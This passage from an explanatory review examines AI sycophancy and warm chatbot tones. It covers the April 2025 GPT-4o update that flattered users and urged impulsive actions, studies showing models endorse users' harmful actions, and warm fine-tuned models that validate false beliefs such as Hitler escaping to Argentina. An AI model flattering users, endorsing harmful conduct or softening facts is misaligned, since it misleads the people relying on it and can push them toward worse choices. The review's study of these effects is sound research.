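where $Q$ is the quality of a reply, $U$ is how much users like it, and $w$ is the weight on liking. Suppose that a frank reply about the café scores 8 for quality and 5 for liking, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. At a weight of 0.2, the frank reply wins by 7.4 to 6.6. At 0.5, the flattering reply wins by 7.5 to 6.5. The switch comes at a weight of one third, so a developer who raises the weight gradually may see little change in which reply wins until it suddenly reverses.

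Something of this kind seems to have happened to GPT-4o, then the main model in OpenAI's ChatGPT, in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was behaving badly. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

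The updated GPT‑4o flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, attributed the "overly supportive but disingenuous" replies to too much emphasis on short-term feedback in the update. OpenAI's later account said that the update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believed that the update's changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

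OpenAI described this as an early assessment. The same update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations, and the company suspected that each change had contributed. To find out how much the thumbs data mattered, OpenAI would have had to train the model with and without it, and neither account includes such a comparison.

OpenAI's account of the testing is firmer, because it could observe the testing directly. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released the model because the users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The test users' approval was not evidence against sycophancy, since sycophancy tends to win approval. OpenAI said it would add tests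 for sycophancy and allow personality problems to block a release.

User approval is only one possible cause of sycophancy. Training a model to sound warm can also make it more sycophantic.

### How often models endorse what people have done

The GPT-4o update was an extreme case that lasted a few days. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined 11 models in ordinary use, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others. The tests ran from March to August 2025, according to an earlier version posted that year under the same title, so all the models are now more than a year old.

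The main measure was the action endorsement rate, the share of replies that explicitly approved of what the user had done or planned to do. The researchers used three sets of material. The first was 3,027 requests for personal advice, which Reddit users and newspaper columnists had also answered. The second was 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask who was at fault. The community had blamed the writer in all of these posts. The third was 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as lying about when a document was sent.

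Humans endorsed the user's action in 39% of the advice cases. Cheng and colleagues write that the models' rate was 48% higher on average, and the press widely reported the overall figure of 49%. If the 48% is a relative increase, the models endorsed about 58% of actions. But the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reads these labels as percentage points, ranging from 38 to 55. On that reading, the models endorsed about 87% of actions, more than twice the human rate.

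That figure leaves out most of the replies. The researchers excluded any that were neutral or only implied approval, because human annotators could not reliably tell the two apart. For the typical model, this left 885 replies to the 3,027 requests, fewer than a third. The rate therefore shows how often models endorse an action when they take a clear position. The researchers also counted the excluded replies in various ways and report that models still endorsed actions far more often than people did.

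The models sided with the writer in 51% of the Reddit disputes. In one, the writer had found no bins in a park and left rubbish hanging from a tree, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". Because the community had blamed the writer in every case, the 51% could reflect either a bias towards the user or bad judgement. A model choosing at random would have scored about 50%. The comparison on general advice is better evidence of bias, although popular Reddit answers may be blunter than the advice most people get from friends.

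The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful actions, which they probably shouldn't have done. The paper gives no human rate for this set, so it doesn't show how much worse the models are than people.

### Being right and making up

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments on how such replies affect people. In the first two, participants imagined that they had written a Reddit post whose author the community had blamed, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. All participants then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The table shows how much approval changed these ratings, on scales from 1 to 7.

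| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real dispute | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Approval had the same kind of effect in all three experiments, but it was smallest in the most realistic one. People probably hold firmer views about their own quarrels than about a stranger's. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of the letters written after a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after an approving one. Nobody sent the letters, but writing an apology is closer to making one than ticking a box is.

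People trusted the approving chatbot more. In the live chat, their trust in its competence was 8% higher, their trust in its integrity was 9% higher, and they were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Similar numbers of people described the approving and disapproving chatbots as objective or unbiased. This is poor calibration, since the approving chatbot was following instructions and would have approved whatever the user had done.

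Labelling the reply as coming from an AI lowered people's trust in it but didn't significantly reduce its influence on their judgement. Similarly, Fogg and Nass's players knew the praise was baseless and still felt better about their work. Telling people about a source may change what they say about it more than how it affects them.

A friendly style did not significantly change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. On this evidence, a chatbot could gently tell someone that she was in the wrong without losing much of the message's effect. Making a sycophantic chatbot less friendly would also do little to fix it.

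The experiments' main weakness is that they compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition. In the live chat, the researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The second version would therefore disapprove whether or not the user was at fault. In the reported figures, people rated their own rightness at about 5.2 after the approving chatbot and 4.2 after the disapproving one. Without ratings from a neutral chatbot, we can't tell whether approval raised the ratings or disapproval lowered them. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this gap and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

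### Comparison with a neutral chatbot

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) supplied the missing comparison with a neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. Cheng and Cinoo Lee, a member of her team, took part in the study. The chatbot gave several perspectives without taking sides, and the model then made a second pass to remove any remaining affirming language.

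Sycophancy had less effect on people's judgement when compared with a neutral chatbot. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. In a separate three-week study with 1,364 people, some of whom had no chatbot, users of the sycophantic version felt more certain of their views than users of a version that challenged them, but not significantly more certain than users of the neutral version. Blame, perspective-taking and certainty aren't the same as willingness to apologise, but these results suggest that much of the difference Cheng and colleagues found may have come from the disapproving chatbot.

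The three-week study did find other effects. Participants had 12 conversations about unwise things they were considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Compared with users of the neutral chatbot, users of the sycophantic one felt more understood by it, found it more helpful and were more inclined to act on its advice. They were also less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that feeling effortlessly understood by a chatbot makes friends and family seem like hard work by comparison. The difference in satisfaction is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and three weeks is too short to tell whether it would grow.

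In another experiment, 500 people talked briefly with all three versions, unlabelled and in random order, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with about a third if people had no preference. Those who chose it tended to say that it had understood them best, while those who chose the challenging version were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. The groups were about equally likely to say that their chosen version gave the most useful advice.

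This preference is less clear in other settings. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants did not prefer the more agreeable AI for advice on decisions. People describing a quarrel may want comfort, while people making a practical decision may mostly want the right answer.

### One-sided facts and overconfidence

A chatbot that agrees with a user about politics raises a further problem, because it usually also supplies reasons. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes three experiments by Steve Rathje and colleagues. The first had 1,083 American participants, and those who discussed gun control with GPT-4o got either an ordinary version or one instructed to validate or challenge their views. The second used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

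Sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while challenging ones made them less so. People considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased. They also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy after talking to a sycophantic chatbot, even though the conversation had been about politics. The flattery experiments suggested the same self-enhancement effect, but here agreement rather than praise seems to have produced it.

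The third experiment tested validation and the selection of facts separately, and used Claude and Gemini as well as GPT-5. One-sided facts made people's views more extreme and certain, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. If a developer removed only the compliments, people might therefore enjoy the chatbot less but still become more extreme in their views.

Ibrahim and colleagues did not find that using a sycophantic chatbot for three weeks, rather than a neutral one, made people rate themselves higher relative to the average person. The effect on self-image may fade soon after a conversation, or it may appear in arguments about politics but not in talk about personal problems. An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by testing both kinds of topic and measuring the effect immediately and again some weeks later.

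### When praise is deserved

A machine can still have good reason to praise. A student who can't tell whether her proof is correct learns something when a tutor says it is, and without that confirmation she may abandon a good approach. Yang and Dorneich's work on automated tutors also suggests encouragement can help.

Praise is informative only if good work receives it more often than bad work. Suppose half of a class's essays are good. If a program praises 80% of the good essays and 20% of the weak ones, a praised essay has an 80% chance of being good. If it praises all the good essays and 90% of the weak ones, the chance is about 53%, barely above the 50% chance for any essay in the class. The second program also withholds the criticism that most of the weak writers needed.

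Criticism can motivate people too. Bracken, Jeffres and Neuendorf (2004), in *Criticism or Praise*, found that people who received text criticism from a computer reported more motivation and a higher opinion of their own ability, and recalled more. They also thought the computer was more intelligent. This suggests that a program doesn't have to flatter people to keep them working, but it doesn't show that all criticism helps. Guyton's blaming messages, for example, lowered players' confidence.

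The same distinction applies to endorsement of conduct. Somebody who reports a colleague's fraud and then worries that she was disloyal may need to hear that she did the right thing. An endorsement rate counts that reply the same as one that excuses a lie, so simply training a model to endorse less would remove some good advice along with the bad. Thumbs-up ratings have a similar limitation. Fogg and Nass's players responded in much the same way to praise they thought they had earned and praise they knew was random, so a model trained on such reactions would learn little about when praise is deserved.

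## How a warm tone changes trust and perceived competence

A chatbot can also sound warm without praising people, for example by greeting them, showing concern or adding a smiling face to its answer. These touches don't show whether the answer is right, but they may change how expert the chatbot seems and how readily people follow its advice.

Researchers usually study the effects of a warm tone using the stereotype content model, which the psychologist Susan Fiske and her colleagues proposed in 2002 to explain how people judge social groups and strangers. In the model, people judge others on warmth, the apparent intention to help rather than harm, and competence, the apparent ability to act on that intention. They judge warmth first, but the two judgements can differ, as when they see a group as kind but not very capable.

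There are two rival predictions about the effect of making an adviser warmer without changing anything else. One is that people who like the adviser will also assume it is competent (spillover), and the other is that friendliness will make it seem less expert (a trade-off). Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, cite a 2018 study that supports the trade-off. In formal settings, smiling emoticons made people seem less competent and no warmer.

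### Setting warmth and competence separately

*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) varied a chatbot's warmth and competence independently. Fifty-eight people, mostly young adults, chatted with Google's Gemini 2.0 about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. The researchers prompted the model to show minimal, medium or maximal levels of each trait. Every participant tried all nine combinations and rated the chatbot from 1 to 7 after two exchanges with each. The table shows how much the ratings rose from the minimal to the maximal level.

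| Rating | More warmth | More competence |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +2.83 | +0.86 |
| Competence | +0.40 | +2.97 |
| Sharing the user's feelings | +1.68 | +0.45 |
| Understanding the user's perspective | +1.33 | +1.02 |
| Trust | +0.60 | +2.31 |

Warmth alone raised perceived competence, but only slightly. This supports the view that warmth spills over into perceived competence rather than reducing it. Warmth also raised trust, though competence had nearly four times as much effect on trust.

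Trust and perceived competence rose between minimal and medium warmth but did not reliably rise further at the maximal level. Coldness may therefore have lowered them more than friendliness raised them. The published prompt defines the two traits but not the three levels, so it is hard to know how cold the coldest chatbot was. The prompt also lists trustworthiness as a mark of warmth, which may account for some of the extra trust.

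Another 57 people talked to versions of the chatbot that varied in two kinds of empathy. Instructions to share the user's feelings made the chatbot seem 1.3 points warmer but didn't reliably change trust or perceived competence. Instructions to understand the user's perspective raised perceived competence by 0.8 points, trust by 0.5, and warmth by only 0.3. A chatbot may therefore gain more trust by understanding what someone is asking than by expressing sympathy. The two kinds of instruction overlapped, however, since those about sharing feelings also made people think the chatbot understood their perspective better.

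Kadambi and colleagues also write that high friendliness without competence made the chatbot seem less human. But they found no statistical interaction between warmth and competence for human-likeness, so their data give that claim little support.

### An assistant that argued against experts

*Personalized to Persuade* measured decisions as well as ratings in an experiment with 407 British participants, who read about a fictional city that planned to build automatic flood barriers. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants said whether they would approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an AI assistant, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Afterward, participants answered both questions again.

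Each participant used one of four versions of the assistant, all of which made the same arguments. The experiment therefore does not measure the loss of accuracy that can occur when developers train a model to be warm. The warm versions opened by praising the question and added emojis. The tailored versions explained the arguments with analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies.

| Assistant | Average loss of confidence in the experts | Initial approvers who switched to rejection |
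|---|---|---|
| Neutral, untailored | 11.5 points | 60% |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 points | 54% |
| Warm, untailored | 4.0 points | 58% |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 points | 56% |

The plainest assistant lowered confidence in the experts the most. Adding warmth to it reduced that drop by nearly 8 points, with an uncertainty range of about 1 to 14. Adding warmth to the tailored assistant made no reliable difference, and warmth had no reliable effect when averaged across both kinds. The results therefore don't show that warmth generally makes advice less persuasive.

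Yazan and colleagues suggest that the neutral assistant seemed cold but competent, which suited a technical judgement about flood risk. This is the trade-off prediction, but the experiment didn't test it directly. On the "competent trust" scale, participants rated the assistant's honesty, lack of bias and integrity, but not its expertise, and scores did not differ reliably between the versions. Praise may also have made people suspicious of the assistant's motives, as it did with Lee's trivia players.

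Decisions hardly varied with tone. Among people who had first approved the budget, 57% switched to rejection whether the assistant was neutral or warm. With about 150 such people on each side, the true difference could still be as large as about 11 percentage points in either direction. The experiment had no group without an assistant, so we can't tell how many people, if any, would have changed their minds anyway. But only 9.5% of those who had first rejected the budget switched to approval, which suggests that the assistant's arguments had a large effect regardless of tone.

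One explanation for the mismatch is that a yes-or-no decision can miss small changes in confidence. Someone whose confidence in the experts falls from 80 to 72 may still approve the budget.

### Agreeing with a warm chatbot's mistakes

The flood budget had no correct answer, so nobody could be wrong to follow the assistant. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports a companion experiment in which 199 people were asked six factual multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country comes second to Brazil in plant biodiversity. A chatbot gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones. The warm version opened with "Amazing question!" and used emotional words and emojis. Participants could check anything online, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

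A warm tone roughly doubled the estimated odds that people would accept a wrong answer from the chatbot ($p = 0.03$). It had no detectable effect on accuracy or on whether people checked the answer.

This evidence is fairly weak. The researchers had predicted the effect, but they tested warmth in eight analyses, and only this one was significant. Warmth's effect on agreement across right and wrong answers combined was not significant ($p = 0.08$), although that analysis had twice as much data.

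If the effect is real, warmth seems to make people more ready to agree in general rather than worse at spotting errors. It raised the odds of accepting right answers by almost as much, though this result narrowly missed significance. On the reported estimates, someone who accepts 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones from a neutral chatbot would accept about 82% of right answers and 58% of wrong ones from a warm one. Her sensitivity, the measure Pak used for how well people tell good chatbot advice from bad, would barely change. Pak's polite chatbot had the opposite effect on bias, making people less willing to accept its answers, so politeness and warmth may not be interchangeable.

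A general readiness to agree could also explain why accuracy didn't change. The chatbot was right half the time, so extra agreement helped on some questions and hurt on others. Suppose also that when the same person rejects a wrong answer, she finds the correct one half the time. Warmth would then raise her accuracy only from 50% to about 51%. If the chatbot were right 90% of the time, warmth would raise her accuracy from 66% to about 76%, but it would also make her miss more of the chatbot's errors.

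Habit affected how often people checked other sources much more than tone did. Eighty-two people visited outside websites for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. People who already trusted chatbots were less likely to check.

### Money, health and customer service

Warmth has done better in some studies of personal advice. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025), 31 people played investors and discussed four shares with each of two AI advisers. One adviser had an extroverted, agreeable persona that was low in conscientiousness. The other had a conscientious persona that was reserved and less agreeable.

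Participants were more willing to use the extroverted adviser (5.5 out of 7) than the other one (4.9). They rated the two advisers' knowledge about equally, which fits neither spillover nor a trade-off. The extroverted adviser received reliably higher emotional trust (how content people felt about relying on it) only from people whose preferences both advisers had mostly understood.

Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that people preferred the adviser that gave worse advice. After talking to the extroverted adviser, participants ranked the shares less like an expert did, with an average correlation of 0.12 against 0.26. But the paper doesn't mark this difference as statistically significant, and it could easily be due to chance, with only four shares to rank and about 30 participants. The personas also differed in several traits besides warmth. *The Decision to Verify* cites the study as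 evidence that people trust an extroverted adviser more despite "objectively worse guidance", but the results don't support so firm a claim.

*Does AI communication strategy matter for health persuasion?* compares three AI health assistants for university students: an empathetic partner, an authoritative expert and a neutral informant. Students learned a lot from all three. With the empathetic assistant, they reported a better relationship, more confidence in their knowledge and a stronger intention to act on the advice.

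The relationship ratings predicted intentions and gains in knowledge did not, but this is too little evidence for the paper's conclusion that emotion matters more than knowledge in this kind of persuasion. A student who is already keen to change her habits may rate both the assistant and her own intentions highly. If nearly everyone learned a lot, the gains in knowledge may also have varied too little to predict intentions.

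The evidence from customers is more mixed. Yazan and colleagues describe earlier work by Xiao and colleagues in which a warm style lowered customers' sense of risk but, unlike a competent style, did not make them more willing to accept a chatbot.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement may come from how researchers produced the warmth. In the flood experiment, participants rated even the neutral assistants 4.5 out of 7 for warmth, and adding greetings, praise and emojis raised that rating by only 0.9 points. Warmth ratings for Kadambi's chatbots spanned 2.8 points. If trust rises in proportion to perceived warmth, trust in the flood experiment should have risen by only about 0.2 points, but the experiment had a good chance of detecting only differences of about 0.4 points or more. Its null result on trust is therefore compatible with Kadambi's small positive one.

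The studies also differed in how many chatbots each participant used. Kadambi's participants used nine and the investors used two, so differences in tone stood out. Participants in both of Yazan's experiments used only one. Most people who use a commercial chatbot also have little to compare it with, so tone may affect their trust less than laboratory comparisons suggest.

The task is another plausible reason. A student told to sleep more probably already believes she should and lacks only the motivation, which encouragement can provide. Someone judging a flood budget needs reasons, which a compliment doesn't provide. Kadambi's results give this explanation only limited support. People found the chatbot warmer and felt closer to it when they discussed relationships or healthy living than when they discussed biology or history, but they didn't trust it more.

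The stakes probably matter too, but none of these experiments varied them. The flood decision had no consequences for the participants, and a correct factual answer earned them 10 pence. The health topics were preventive and low-risk, and according to the paper on the three assistants, an authoritative style may suit urgent or complex medical decisions better. Someone who has just had a worrying test result might think a cheerful assistant doesn't understand how serious it is, or might be too frightened to take in a blunt message.

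### What people say and whether they follow

People's comments about a warm system don't reliably show whether they follow its advice. The investors said they were more willing to use the extroverted adviser, but their choices of shares did not show that it had helped them more. *The Decision to Verify* describes the influence of warmth on agreement as subconscious. If so, people interviewed about why they trusted a chatbot may not mention its tone, and a developer who relied on interviews could miss the effect.

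In the flood experiment, people's trust in the assistant also differed from their reliance on it for reasons unrelated to tone. People who said they were more familiar with AI terms rated the assistant as less honest and more biased, yet they were more likely to reject the experts' budget after talking to it, as it had argued they should. They may have judged the arguments on their merits without trusting the source, or they may have overestimated their ability to judge them.

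Donations are a better measure than stated intentions because donors give up money. Yazan and colleagues cite work by Shi and colleagues in which people's ratings of a fundraising chatbot's warmth correlated with how much they donated. But generous people may rate others as warmer, so the correlation doesn't show that a friendlier chatbot would raise more money.

Evidence about patients' behaviour is even scarcer. According to *Is More Perceived Empathy Better?*, a commentary on a review of AI empathy in health care, none of the reviewed studies measured trust directly. The commentary calls for trials that record adherence, safety and health outcomes as well as perceived empathy. A trial of medication reminders, for example, could compare warm and plain wording by counting the doses people take over several months.

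## How a chatbot's tone is set, and what warmth training does to accuracy

The warm and neutral assistants in the flood experiment made the same arguments. Outside the laboratory, making a chatbot friendlier may also change what it tells people, and this risk seems to depend partly on how the developer sets the tone.

### Four ways to set the tone

The most direct method is fine-tuning on rewritten replies. A developer collects conversations, rewrites the chatbot's side of them in the desired tone, and trains the model to reproduce the new version. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss

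$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the conversation so far, $y_t$ is the piece of text at position $t$ in the rewritten reply, and $p$ is the probability that the model gives to that piece after all the earlier ones. The sum treats "I'm so sorry to hear that" and the name of a drug alike. If the warm examples are also a little vaguer or more agreeable than the originals, the model learns that too.

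This kind of training is cheap enough that a small company can change the tone of any model whose weights are public. A common technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. For a block of weights with 4,096 rows and columns, it might train about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Preference training, which trains a model on people's approval, can shift its tone without anyone choosing it, as seems to have happened with GPT-4o in April 2025. A system prompt adds an instruction such as "be friendly and encouraging" and leaves the weights unchanged. Personality settings let the user choose the tone, and a developer can implement one by adding a few lines to the system prompt. OpenAI published a help page on customising ChatGPT's personality in 2025.

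| Method | What it changes | Who controls it | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on rewritten replies | The weights | The developer, or a company adapting its model | Go back to the earlier model |
| Preference training | The weights | The developer, and indirectly the raters | Go back to the earlier model |
| System prompt | The instructions | The developer or the company running the chatbot | Edit the text |
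| Personality setting | Usually the instructions | The user, from a list the developer wrote | Choose another setting |

Developers have said publicly that they want warmth. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) quotes a February 2025 specification in which OpenAI asks for models that are "empathetic" and "engaging", and a 2024 document in which Anthropic aims for a "warm relationship" with users. Later statements put more emphasis on limits. According to Hindustan Times' *The three chatbot behaviors that can drive humans to delusional thinking*, Google said in April 2026 that it had trained Gemini not to reinforce false beliefs and to "gently distinguish subjective experience ...". OpenAI reported that, by its own measurements, sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6% in GPT-5.

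### Warmer replies with the same facts

Ibrahim and Hafner, who also worked on the comparison of sycophantic and neutral chatbots, worked with Rocher to test whether a developer can change a model's tone without affecting its accuracy. They published their results in *Nature* in April 2026.

The researchers began with a public collection of about 100,000 conversations donated by ChatGPT users. They drew equal numbers of six kinds of request, including factual questions, requests for advice, and requests that the chatbot had refused. They included refusals so that the training wouldn't teach the models to stop refusing. The final set had 1,617 conversations with 3,667 replies. GPT-4o rewrote each reply to sound warmer, under instructions to preserve its exact meaning and factual accuracy.

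The researchers then trained five models on the rewritten replies: GPT-4o itself and four models with public weights, Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b. They scored a text's warmth by how much more likely it was to follow "My friend said" than "The stranger said", and made the same comparison with similar pairs of openings. The scores rose steeply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so the researchers used the versions of the models saved after the second pass. Human raters also judged the new models' replies warmer.

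Each original model and its warm version wrote free-form answers to questions from four test sets. TriviaQA covers general knowledge, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, MedQA covers medicine, and Disinfo, a set of 125 questions, covers conspiracy theories. The researchers reworded the medical exam questions so that users seemed to be asking about a relative. GPT-4o marked the answers, and people checked a sample of its marking.

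Warm models had higher error rates than the originals on every test set, by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The researchers also added short remarks to the questions, such as the user saying they felt down or guessing the wrong answer. The table shows how much higher the warm models' error rates were than the originals' in each case, averaged across models and test sets.

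| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.43 |
| Any emotion | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Deference to the chatbot | 5.24 |
| A remark about how much was at stake | 7.42 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The gap widened mainly with sadness, while anger and happiness made no significant difference to it. A false belief also increased the original models' errors, and the 11 points are the warm models' additional errors.

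The Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the researchers work, published two of the exchanges. When a user suggested that Hitler had escaped to Argentina, the warm model said that many people believed this and that declassified documents supported it. The original model said that he had killed himself in Berlin. Another user asked whether the Moon landings had been real, and the warm model replied that there were "lots of differing opinions". That user hadn't stated a belief, so the warm model wasn't agreeing with anyone when it treated a settled question as a matter of opinion.

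### Why the headlines disagree

Three sources describe the effect of warmth training on accuracy as different quantities, none of which is the average. The *Nature* paper's abstract gives the increase in errors as 10 to 30 percentage points. The institute's press release says the warm models made "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes". Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026), introducing that release online, say that warmth training makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate".

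Suppose a model gets 15% of questions wrong and warmth training adds the average 7.4 percentage points, raising its error rate to 22.4%. It now makes about 50% more mistakes but is only about 9% less accurate, because its share of right answers has fallen from 85% to 77.6%. A rise of 30 percentage points would triple its mistakes.

The paper's range of 10 to 30 points seems to describe individual models in the harder conditions, since the averages for the four test sets are all below 10. The paper also reports an average relative increase of 60.3%. Test sets with few initial errors have a large influence on that average. If errors double from 4% to 8%, the test set contributes a 100% increase, though only four more answers in a hundred are wrong. The average of 7.43 points is the best single figure for a plain question, and 11 or 12 points is a better guide when the user is sad or mistaken.

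An earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), has nearly the same results under a firmer title. The change from "makes" to "can" was justified, because the cause of the increase in errors is less certain than the increase itself.

### Whether warmth is to blame

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the training examples contain, so Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether something other than warmth explained the increase in errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, but adjusting for length reduced the increase in errors only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

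In the most informative check, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the originals. If fine-tuning itself had caused the loss of accuracy, the cold models should have become less accurate too.

This check has two weaknesses. The researchers trained the cold version of GPT-4o at a lower learning rate than the warm one because its training was less stable, so for that model the two versions differed in how strongly they were trained as well as in tone. More importantly, a cold style may improve accuracy. If fine-tuning on these conversations reduces accuracy somewhat and directness increases it, the two effects could cancel out and make fine-tuning look harmless. The comparison shows that tone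 matters, but a neutral version is needed to tell whether warmth lowers accuracy or coldness raises it.

The researchers also used a system prompt to ask three of the original models to be warm. Accuracy fell in some cases, by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b when users stated false beliefs, but the effects were smaller and less consistent than with fine-tuning. Since a prompt doesn't change a model's weights, these losses can't be a side effect of fine-tuning.

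Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two explanations. People often soften unwelcome truths to save face, so warm wording and evasive content may go together in the text that models learn from, and training for one may bring out the other. Human raters may also have rewarded warmth over correctness during earlier preference training. Both would explain why accuracy fell further when users expressed sadness, since people are especially reluctant to contradict someone who is upset.

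A more mundane possibility is that GPT-4o softened some facts when it rewrote the replies. The researchers compared 50 of the rewrites with the originals. Even if all 50 were faithful, as many as 6% of the full set, or about 220 replies, could have been unfaithful. It isn't clear that so few bad examples could produce the result.

### The neutral comparison

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) supplied a neutral version in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on 15,870 conversations from the same kind of ChatGPT logs, keeping the original replies. They also trained the models on warm rewrites. In a separate experiment, they used 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions, again with warm replies. The table gives the average change in accuracy across the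 three models, calculated from the paper's results.

| Test set | Original replies | Warm rewrites | Warm replies to test-like questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −7.0 points | −5.7 points | −0.7 points |
| TriviaQA | −7.0 points | −6.7 points | −1.0 points |
| MedQA | −5.0 points | −5.3 points | 0.0 points |

Training on ordinary replies did about as much harm as training on warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the cause is a mismatch between training and testing, because the models were trained on long conversations and then tested on single factual questions. Warm training did little harm on these tests when the training examples resembled the test questions. This result is less surprising given that those examples came from the training portions of datasets like those in the tests.

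The age of the replies may also matter. Replies in old chat logs come from early versions of ChatGPT, so a model trained on them may pick up their mistakes. Ibrahim's cold models were trained on replies that GPT-4o had rewritten, which could help explain why they kept more of their accuracy.

Shi and colleagues' tests were poorly suited to detecting the failures that Ibrahim and colleagues reported. Shi's team used multiple-choice questions for TruthfulQA and MedQA, which leave a model little room to be evasive. On their sycophancy test, the three models resisted agreeing with the user only 4% to 6% of the time before any training, so the scores could hardly get worse. The models Shi's team tested were also small, and the only one of Ibrahim's models to lose general knowledge was the smallest.

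Some of Shi and colleagues' own results suggest that warmth does matter. They trained three models on warm replies to test-like questions, and all three models' scores fell by 9 to 23 points on an honesty test, which measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. When the tone of the replies was matched to the topic instead, two models lost 6 and 8 points and the third gained 20. The test has only 125 questions, so the individual figures are rough, but the warm version scored lower than the matched version for all three models.

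Warm system prompts had mixed effects on accuracy. One reduced GPT-4o-mini's score on TriviaQA from 73.2% to 62.0%. It also halved Llama-8b's score on medical reasoning but raised its score on school mathematics from 39.0% to 64.6%, perhaps because the long prompt led it to work step by step. The two studies' findings on emotion also conflict. Shi and colleagues added emotional remarks to factual questions and found that the models mostly became more honest and slightly less sycophantic, though their medical reasoning usually got worse. One model sometimes referred people to crisis services instead of answering a medical question.

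The studies show that fine-tuning on old chat logs can damage small models regardless of tone. They also give good reason to think that warmth makes larger models err more when users are sad or mistaken. To measure how much more, a researcher would have to train larger models on warm, neutral and cold versions of the same replies and have them give free-form answers. Newer models would also be worth testing, since all five of Ibrahim's date from 2024.

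Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that commercial developers may use better training methods, and that users may rarely combine a personal disclosure with a factual question in one message. But small companies that build companion chatbots are likely to use fine-tuning much like the study's.

### Keeping warmth and accuracy together

A developer could vary the tone with the task. Shi and colleagues trained models to be direct about mathematics, professional about medicine, firm with users who wanted agreement, and warm only when giving emotional support. This raised Llama-8b's resistance to sycophancy from 3.7% to 9.6%, but the model still agreed with the user about nine times out of ten. Matching the tone to the task can also remove warmth where people want it. When the researchers applied the same idea to the chat logs, the models' scores on mental health questions fell, whereas uniform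 warmth raised them. Many real messages also don't fit a single category. For example, someone who writes that she feels stupid because she can't solve an equation needs both a correct solution and some kindness.

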